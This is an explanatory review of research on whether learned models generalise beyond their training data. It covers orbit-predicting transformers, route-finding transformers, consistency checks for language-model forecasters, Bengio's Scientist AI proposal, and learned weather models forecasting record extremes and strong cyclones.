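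Using the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found one reason, which is that small errors accumulate when a network uses its own predictions as inputs to forecast many steps ahead. In their tests, the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Bins limit this accumulation because they allow only a fixed set of positions. Adding random noise to the past positions during training also works, because the network learns to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate forecasts than bins for every size of training set.

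These two changes still didn't produce Newton's solution. Liu and colleagues obtained it by also shortening the context, which is the number of past positions the network can use. In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 · current − previous + a · Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, or force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun. A network that can see 100 positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

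| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The ellipse column covers the lengths of the two axes and a vector that gives the ellipse's direction and elongation. The change from one solution to the other was gradual between these two context lengths.

### Better forecasts from the ellipse

The network with the long context predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being more robust to noise. For example, in the units of their simulation, a planet circling at distance 1 has a speed of 1. If two positions 0.2 time units apart are each wrong by 0.01, the speed calculated from them can be wrong by 0.1, or 10 per cent. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of these errors.

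A developer who chose the network with the lowest forecast error would therefore choose the one that encodes the force less well, even though the data were clean and came from a known law. The assumption that only the last two positions matter contains no information about gravity, yet it was enough to change which solution the network learned. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* claims that the correct model is "impossible to learn" without such assumptions, but the experiments show only that these particular networks didn't learn it without them.

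Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem by using one planet, one time interval instead of two, and a star whose mass was the same in every system. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls on it. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a network given only two positions could not calculate how sharply the planet's path bends, and would need at least a third. The remedy that worked on the simpler problem would therefore need some change to work on the original one.

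### Readable is not the same as used

A linear probe can show that a network contains information about force, but not that the network uses it to predict. The formula for the next position gives a specific reason for caution, because rearranging it gives

a ≈ (next position − 2 · current + previous) / Δt².

The two components of the acceleration are weighted sums of the three positions, so if an accurate network keeps those positions in a readable form, the components are readable too, even if the network never calculates gravity. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so its high R² is better evidence that the network calculates gravity. To show that the network uses the force, researchers would have to change the force's value inside the network and check whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly, as others did with the board state inside an Othello network.

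In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original kind of transformer does learn about force and that fine-tuning destroys what it has learned. They repeated the force test on 50 sets of orbits with unfamiliar settings. The predicted forces had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones when they left the network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe, but 0.05 when they fine-tuned the whole network. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so fine-tuning did not reward the network for preserving more general knowledge.

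The evidence for Newton's law itself is weaker. The best formula for the probe's predictions contained a 1/r² term, but it omitted the two masses that multiply 1/r² in Newton's law and included an extra term with a sine. The probe was also inaccurate for Venus and Uranus.

Internò and colleagues have a good case against the claim that the network contains no information about force. Their objection is weaker against the inductive bias probe, which tests what a network does when someone trains it further. A physicist who fine-tuned this transformer to predict forces would get poor predictions, however much information about force it contained beforehand.

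Other experiments show a gap between what a network contains and what it can use. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that language models often encode the structure of a new task in their internal activations but can't use it for prediction. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit transformers with the same 7,000 bins and also trained them to report the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the forecasts, although the network didn't use the extra output when forecasting. However, Christou and colleagues warn that more accurate readings of a physical quantity don't automatically improve long forecasts.

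They had clearer success when they used physics to generate the forecast. One of their models took two images of a pendulum as input and calculated its motion with learned equations of mechanics. Over 400 steps, its typical error was about 13 degrees, compared with about 50 for a model that repeatedly predicted features of the next image. The mechanical model also received extra training on accelerations and energy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its structure.

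### Would Newton's solution travel better?

Liu and colleagues suggest that a network needs to learn the mechanism in order to generalise to situations radically unlike its training data. They offer this as speculation and report no test of it.

It is plausible for some changes. If a collision gave a planet a sudden push, the positions before and after it would lie on different ellipses. A network that fits one ellipse to its last 100 positions would predict wrongly until the old ones had dropped out of its context, whereas the force rule would need only two new positions. But if the star lost half its mass, the force rule would predict a path that bends twice as sharply as the real one. This change alters the mechanism that the network has learned, much as a new strain of the pathogen made the causal rule fail in the blood-test example.

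Networks can also extrapolate without finding the exact law. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes transformers that reproduced the overall behaviour of simple equations at parameter values outside their training range. For one equation, the logistic map, whose values lie between 0 and 1, the learned rule was off by at most about 0.04. Its response to a change in the parameter was off by about a fifth, and the paper calls such a rule "a smooth surrogate rather than a recovered equation".

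Scientists who already know part of the physics can build it into the network. According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), researchers can recover Newton's law from orbits by using a network that represents bodies and the forces between each pair. The review adds that built-in physics helps a network extrapolate when the physics is correct, but can hide a new effect if imposed too rigidly.

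## Internal consistency: a route predictor and language model forecasters

Researchers could judge the orbit transformer because they already knew Newton's law. Internal consistency is often easier to check, but a consistent model can still be wrong, so researchers need separate evidence of whether consistency helps when conditions change.

### Driving directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give driving directions in Manhattan. Each training example gave an origin and a destination, followed by the compass direction of every step of a route between them. The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets.

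The researchers made three training sets. The first used the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second used the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third used random walks through the streets.

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every next step they predicted was legal. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their complete routes were also legal, even for pairs of places not in the training data. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from a network's activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

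### Two tests from automata theory

A street map is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which each permitted step leads to exactly one next state. Each state combines the driver's current corner and the destination. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states in the simplest form of such a system, some sequence of steps is legal from one and illegal from the other.

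That sequence can be long, so checking one step at a time reveals little. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move on more than 99 per cent of boards, even though it keeps no record of the board.

They therefore test longer sequences. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. A network "allows" a continuation if it gives each step a probability above 1 per cent. A pair passes only if the test finds no disagreement.

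The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states and looks at the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Precision is the share of differences found by the network that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the network finds.

| Training routes | Legal next steps | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
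| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would score badly on this test. If streets lead north and east from a corner and the shortest route goes north, such a predictor gives "east" almost no probability, and the test treats this as if the street to the east didn't exist. The compression score of 0.10 is harder to explain this way, because the shortest route from a corner to a destination is the same however the driver reached the corner.

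Vafa and colleagues wrote a program to reconstruct the map implied by the networks' directions. It started with the real intersections, used real streets wherever it could, and added a false street only when a route required one. The map it drew from the random-walk network's routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. As a control, they took correct routes and inserted random errors as often as the network made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes by a system that had the right map.

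### What happens at a detour

Vafa and colleagues then forced the networks off their chosen routes. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were legal.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
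| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data had about 40 steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, roughly a third of such routes will include at least one. The share of legal routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most of the affected routes illegal. Even when the researchers replaced half of the random-walk network's steps with the legal step it had ranked lowest, 93 per cent of its routes were legal.

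Vafa and colleagues attribute the failures to incoherent world models. The network that scored best on the two tests also handled detours best, which supports their explanation. But that network was trained on random walks, which could explain both results. Random walks contain many turns that lead away from any sensible route, while shortest routes contain none. Detours were therefore a much larger distribution shift for the network trained on shortest routes, just as sketches were unfamiliar to some versions of CLIP but not to others.

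Network size is unlikely to be the main reason the random-walk network handled detours better. The network trained with altered street lengths was just as large, but it handled them no better than the much smaller network trained on the shortest routes. Handling detours also doesn't require full consistency, since the random-walk network failed the compression test half the time.

The researchers found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games passed both tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at both. Varied training data also helped in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), which tested whether networks learned a rule when particular words could also predict the answer in training. When the test reversed those associations, networks trained on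 a vocabulary of 100 failed if the training data was fully biased, but networks trained on a larger vocabulary succeeded at every level of bias.

Language models showed similar gaps. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different lists of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53.

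### Probabilities that contradict each other

The automata tests require the true map to establish that two routes end at the same corner, but probability forecasts can be checked for consistency using only the rules of probability.

Suppose a forecaster gives a politician a 60 per cent chance of winning her party's nomination (A), and a 50 per cent chance of winning the election if she is nominated (B given A). He also gives her a 40 per cent chance of winning both (A and B). These forecasts can't all be right, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, not 0.4. If he is willing to buy and sell bets at the prices his forecasts imply, someone who knows nothing about politics can take 10 dollars from him whatever happens.

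| The bettor's trade | Wins both | Nominated, then loses | Not nominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells him, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if she wins both | −60 | +40 | +40 |
| Buys, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if she wins the election, with a refund if she isn't nominated | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Buys, for $30, a ticket that pays $50 if she is nominated | +20 | +20 | −30 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

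A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. It proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. Raising the first to 80 per cent, raising the second to 67 per cent or lowering the third to 30 per cent would remove the contradiction.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using contradictions to find mistakes in models whose answers people can't verify. They tested two of OpenAI's language models on 380 questions about the future. Each check scored the size of a contradiction from 0 to 1, and the table shows how often the score was above 0.2. For the first check, a score above 0.2 means the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80 or more than 120 per cent.

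| Check | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Sports records and running totals never move backwards | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6 | 58.8 |

Random variation explained only a small part of this. When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many large contradictions as when they reworded it. GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 on the three simpler checks but only slightly better on the last, which involves conditional probabilities.

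A model can also be extremely good at its task and still contradict itself. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. If a board has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting it shouldn't change who is winning. Yet on 6.1 per cent of such boards, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the consistency check.

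These boards were artificial, and positions without pawns are rare in expert games. On positions from real games, swapping the two players' sides caused a change that large only 0.07 per cent of the time. The two checks differ, so this comparison can't prove that Leela is less consistent on unfamiliar positions, but we would expect such a result if consistency came partly from familiarity.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

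In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. The forecasters were eight language models, some with different prompts, and the answers to the questions became known only after the models' training data ended.

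One of their measures of inconsistency generalises the sure profit in the table. It is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee against a market whose prices are the forecasts and move as people trade. For an event forecast at p and its opposite forecast at q, the profit is

−2 · log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the profit is about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. With p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, the total is again wrong by 10 percentage points, but the profit is nearly six times as large because the same error yields more profit near 0 and 1. The politician's three forecasts score about 0.011 and just fail. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on an event and its opposite more than half the time.

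A second measure is how far the forecasts are from those of someone who simulates the world many times and counts how often each event happens. The next table gives the correlation between this measure and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A positive number means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The second column shows whether someone who answers 50 per cent to everything would pass.

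| Check | Does "always 50%" pass? | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and not-P add up to 1 | Yes | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Reworded questions get the same answer | Yes | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| If P implies Q, then P is no likelier than Q | Yes | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | Yes | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | Yes | 0.72 | 0.71 |
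| "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | Yes | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| P is the weighted average of P given Q and P given not-Q | Yes | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| (P or Q) = P + (Q without P) | No | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | No | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| The same rule for three events | No | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Average of all ten | No | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Only four checks have a correlation above 0.6 for both sets of questions, and these include all three that catch the forecaster who always says 50 per cent. That makes sense, because a check is a poor test of knowledge if a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything.

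Paleka and colleagues point out that the correlations come from few forecasters. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with forecasting accuracy, though less strongly (0.55 and 0.38). Consistency checks therefore seem useful for ranking forecasters on questions nobody can answer yet. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 checks on events that will be settled by 2028.

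### Removing the contradictions

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, removing a forecaster's contradictions might improve it. Paleka and colleagues built a system, ArbitrageForecaster, that replaces a language model's forecasts on several related questions with the consistent forecasts that would earn the bettor the largest sure profit. In the politician's case, 60, 50 and 40 per cent would become about 63, 56 and 35.

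The system made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the checks it enforced, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but contradictions between reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

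The betting argument guarantees an improvement only in the total score of the three forecasts. If we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the corrected forecasts have a better total than the originals in every possible outcome, though the guaranteed gain is only the bettor's profit, here 0.011. A single forecast can still get worse. If the politician isn't nominated, the new forecast of 63 per cent for her nomination is worse than the old 60, and all the improvement is in the forecast that she would win both. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the corrected answer to the original question, so the guarantee doesn't cover that answer on its own.

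The experiment was also limited because, given the cost, Paleka and colleagues enforced only three of the ten checks, those on opposites, reworded questions and weighted averages. The forecaster who always says 50 per cent passes all three. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks would be hard without a consistent world model, but their experiment doesn't test this. Enforcing the rule for conditional probabilities, which correlated strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions, would have been more informative.

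### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to be consistent from the start. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general form for such methods, which minimise the average of

d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)),

where x is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of asking it, f is the model's answer and d measures how much the answers differ. The correct answer doesn't appear in this formula, and a model that replied "yes" to everything would achieve a perfect score.

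In practice, training starts with a model that has already learned a good deal and makes its answers more consistent. Suppose a model answers a question correctly for seven of ten wordings, and training extends the majority answer to all ten. Accuracy on this question rises from 70 to 100 per cent. If the model was right for only three wordings, accuracy falls from 30 per cent to zero. Consistency training should therefore help where a model is mostly right and do harm where it is mostly wrong, as it may well be under unfamiliar conditions.

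Earlier work found that one such method made models more consistent but less accurate, but recent results are fairly encouraging. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports a method that raised F1, a common measure of accuracy, on 9 of 11 data sets, with an average gain of about 9 per cent. Its developers also tested models on data sets and prompt formats left out of training.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) examined whether the formula could lead a model to learn a few safe stock answers for its training questions, which would make its accuracy collapse on other questions. The researchers trained a system that looks up documents before answering, then tested it on a different collection of questions. They saw no collapse in accuracy. Consistency improved, in one test from 53.2 to 56.8, but by less than it did on the training collection.

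Other researchers have trained models to give the same answer in different languages. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), agreement with the English answers rose by 3 to 18 percentage points on an exam outside the training data, across eleven languages and five models. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports gains on unfamiliar tests after training on school mathematics. On one of these tests, the gains averaged 2.1 per cent for the smallest of three models and 4.7 per cent for the largest. Larger gains for larger models would fit the arithmetic of the ten wordings, since a more capable model is more often right before this training.

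The shifts in all these studies are new wordings, languages and collections of questions, none of which changes the correct answer to a question. The developers knew beforehand that wording and language shouldn't matter, just as the designers of greyscale digits knew that colour was irrelevant. So the results are good evidence that consistency carries over to new ways of asking, but they don't show that a consistent model predicts better when the world changes.

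### Averaging over explanations

Perfect consistency would not show that a forecaster has the right causal structure. Two Gaussian models, X → Y and Y → X, fit the same data, and a forecaster could rely on either one and pass all ten of Paleka's checks.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a predictor that would keep both models in use until evidence distinguishes between them. They call the design Scientist AI and intend it as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. Its world model generates causal theories and weights each one by how well it explains the data and how short its description is. Its inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by approximating the weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

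If the two Gaussian models had equal weight, the system would divide its prediction for do(X = 3) equally between a bell curve centred on 3 and another centred on 0. Ordinary training doesn't favour this, because a network that relies entirely on one of the models fits the training data just as well. Averaging shows the user that the data haven't settled which model is right, and an experiment on X would quickly shift the weight to one of them.

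Bengio and colleagues also give a reason to expect better predictions under new conditions. The world model can simulate situations that are rare in real data, and the inference machine can train on the simulations. They compare this with the board game Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became better than any human by training on games generated from the rules. Go is a favourable example because its rules are known exactly and never change. They acknowledge that such methods have generally worked less well when the system has to learn the world model itself.

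Scientist AI would also have to give explanations with "internal coherence", measured by the probability that all the statements in an explanation are true together. This should make its answers more consistent, but whether they are also true depends on which theories its search covers. Bengio and colleagues say the search could miss a good theory, and they suggest supplying every theory that human scientists have proposed so that at least those are included.

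The experimental evidence so far is thin. Researchers have trained neural networks to generate causal models and sample them in approximately the right proportions, but only for short theories in particular fields. Bengio and colleagues say no one has yet shown how these methods can work on a larger scale.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version, in which training works by removing inconsistencies between the predictor's beliefs and its evidence. To keep the system from treating a popular falsehood as a fact, the method would record most text as something that somebody said. For example, "The Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is accelerating upwards" would be a fact about the society, and the predictor would separately estimate whether the claim is true. The paper lists requirements for this conversion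 but gives no finished algorithm. It also assumes that true facts will usually be the best explanation of what people say, and leaves that assumption for others to test.

Another requirement, which concerns distribution shift, is that every future event must follow a mechanism that already governed some past event. This is reasonable for the laws of physics, and a system that had found those mechanisms could combine them in new ways. It is harder to satisfy for a disease with a new strain or an economy under a new policy, unless the theory includes a deeper mechanism that stayed the same, such as how people form their expectations. The paper's safety theorem compares the trained predictor with an ideal reasoner who has the same data, but Bengio and colleagues leave open whether those data contain enough information to recognise a danger.

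## Weather models facing storms stronger than any in their training data

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between predictors built on physical laws and predictors that learn from data alone. Both kinds now make forecasts every day, and heat, wind or rain regularly breaks past records.

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. It uses approximate rules, called parameterisations, for processes too small for the cells, such as individual clouds. Other models are usually compared with the system run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). This system produces a single detailed forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is.

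Learned models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet contain no physical equations. They train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (a reanalysis) that comes from a physics-based model with small adjustments to fit observations. FourCastNet, for example, is a neural network M that computes

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere, described by 20 variables on a grid with points about 28 km apart, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training adjusts θ until the outputs match the next state in ERA5 as closely as possible. For a five-day forecast, the program applies M 20 times, each time to its own last output. Learned models run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based ones, but most still need a physics-based system to supply the starting state.

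Forecasting agencies have begun to use learned models alongside physics-based ones. ECMWF has built its own, called AIFS. During the 2025 Atlantic season, the US National Hurricane Center received experimental forecasts from Google's WeatherNext Cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the centre's forecasters have begun using WeatherNext Cyclones for official forecasts. In a simulation, adding the model to the average of models the centre relies on improved forecasts of storm position by 28 per cent and of wind speed by 6 per cent. The small gain for wind speed means that the physics-based models still contribute a lot.

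### Removing the strong storms

Tropical cyclones (hurricanes or typhoons) range from Category 1 to Category 5, the strongest. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They made five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, then tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023.

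The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, Category 3 begins at roughly 988 hectopascals (hPa) and Category 5 at 970. To remove strong storms, they deleted every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which took out about a quarter of the data.

| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
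|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms removed everywhere | Storms barely strengthen past 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms removed in the western Pacific | Pacific storms strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms removed in the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

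Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. Nearly all forecasts from networks trained on strong storms had Lee reaching Category 5. Every forecast from networks trained without such storms had Lee weakening at first, then keeping a pressure above 980 hPa for five days. These networks also predicted weakening when the researchers started them from a storm that was already strong.

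A forecaster could not have spotted the problem from the usual scores, because the networks trained without strong storms predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others did. The comparison with networks trained after random data was removed rules out the smaller training set as the cause.

The results for single oceans show that strong storms elsewhere helped FourCastNet forecast strong storms in the Pacific, even though its inputs indirectly reveal location and it could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. This is transfer, because the network had examples of storms this strong from other oceans. Extrapolation would have meant working out how a Category 5 storm behaves from Category 1 and 2 storms, which obey the same physical laws. A network that had learned those laws should have needed the strong examples much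 less.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms from outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help FourCastNet forecast the strong tropical ones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Like CLIP with sketches, FourCastNet needed training examples of roughly the right kind.

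Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts for physical consistency. In a mature tropical cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference nearly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number representing the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, and the networks trained on all the data did no better, within the margin of error, than those trained without strong storms. Physical consistency therefore doesn't explain why the first group forecast Category 5 storms and the second couldn't.

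FourCastNet is older than its main rivals and takes less compute to train. Sun and colleagues expect other models, which learn in much the same way, to have the same limit, but they haven't retrained any of them.

### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Five days earlier, GraphCast and AIFS had both forecast more than 50 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that the training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain, so the forecasts may not have required extrapolation.

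To test whether GraphCast had relied on similar storms outside the Dubai area, researchers fine-tuned it on data in which those storms never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The retrained model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. The data for Dubai hadn't changed, so the original forecast must have depended on rain in other places.

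This is good evidence of transfer, but it is weaker evidence against extrapolation than the cyclone experiment. The researchers capped the heavy rain instead of removing the storms, so in the altered data rainfall never exceeded 30 mm, however moist the air was. Even a method that could extrapolate would have learned that false limit.

GraphCast also underestimates extremes that fall well within its training range. A storm over Florida in December 2023 brought 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast predicted about 60 mm, although its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing. If a model predicts a sharp band of rain slightly too far east, training penalises it both for the rain it missed and for the rain that never fell, so a blurred forecast with a lower peak risks a smaller penalty.

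### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, Fuxi, on many more events. They counted a record whenever the value at a point on land went beyond every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. These records aren't independent, because a single heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring points.

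The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but for record-breaking weather HRES had smaller errors than all of them at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, while HRES's errors grew only slightly with that margin for heat and wind and hardly at all for cold. The results for 2018 were similar.

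Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned forecasts have something like a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

However, a model can underestimate larger records by more even if its forecasts have no ceiling. Suppose temperature has a predictable part and an unpredictable part, both bell-shaped, and the unpredictable part makes up 15 per cent of the variance. The forecast with the lowest mean squared error is the predictable part alone. On average, it will be 1.5 degrees too low on days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, and 1.8 degrees too low on days 12 degrees above normal. If forecasts had already reached a hard ceiling, the error would grow by the full 2 degrees between those days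 instead of 0.3.

A single physical simulation doesn't smooth its forecast in this way. If its temperatures vary as much as real ones and have a correlation of 0.9 with them, its forecasts will be only 1 and 1.2 degrees too low on those days, even though its mean squared error over all days is a third larger. A learned model could therefore be more accurate overall but less accurate on record-breaking days, just because its training rewards cautious forecasts.

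Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* and compare ensembles instead. They tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2, two learned models that produce many possible forecasts, on heat over land in 2022. They also included ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical correction. The Brier scores in the table are for forecasts three days ahead.

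| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble (%) | Improvement in Brier score for records over ECMWF's ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45 | – |
| ECMWF, statistically corrected | 9–16 | 14 |
| GenCast | 11–21 | 21 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17 | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues had expected such models to have the same difficulty with record-breaking weather, since the models train on the same history. That now looks wrong, at least for heat. But ECMWF's ensemble was easy to beat on the first measure because its forecasts were too similar to one another. A statistical correction with no new physics closed that gap, though not the gap in Brier scores.

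Zhang and colleagues had also anticipated part of the objection. They compared GraphCast and HRES using only cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate, although there were far fewer of these cases. The two studies are therefore compatible if the smoothed forecasts of 2020 had a real weakness that newer models have reduced.

Neither study repeats the experiment that left cyclones out of the training data. A heat record for one place and month may be an ordinary temperature somewhere else, so a model could predict it by transferring what it learned from other places. The 2022 test also used records up to 2017, and newer models may have trained on more extreme values from later years.

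### How developers improved cyclone forecasts

Learned weather models make cyclones too weak partly because of their training data. ERA5's grid points are 28 km apart, which blurs the narrow ring of strongest winds, so even a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would underestimate a storm's strength. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*. They used a second neural network to turn the output of learned weather models into well-calibrated forecasts of storm strength up to five days ahead.

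WeatherNext Cyclones instead trains on global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a detailed physics-based hurricane model. Alet and colleagues say these results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events.

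They do challenge it as a general claim about forecasting. But the developers achieved this by adding more information about extreme storms to the training data, as the experiment with missing cyclones suggests doing. They didn't test the model on storms stronger than any it had trained on.

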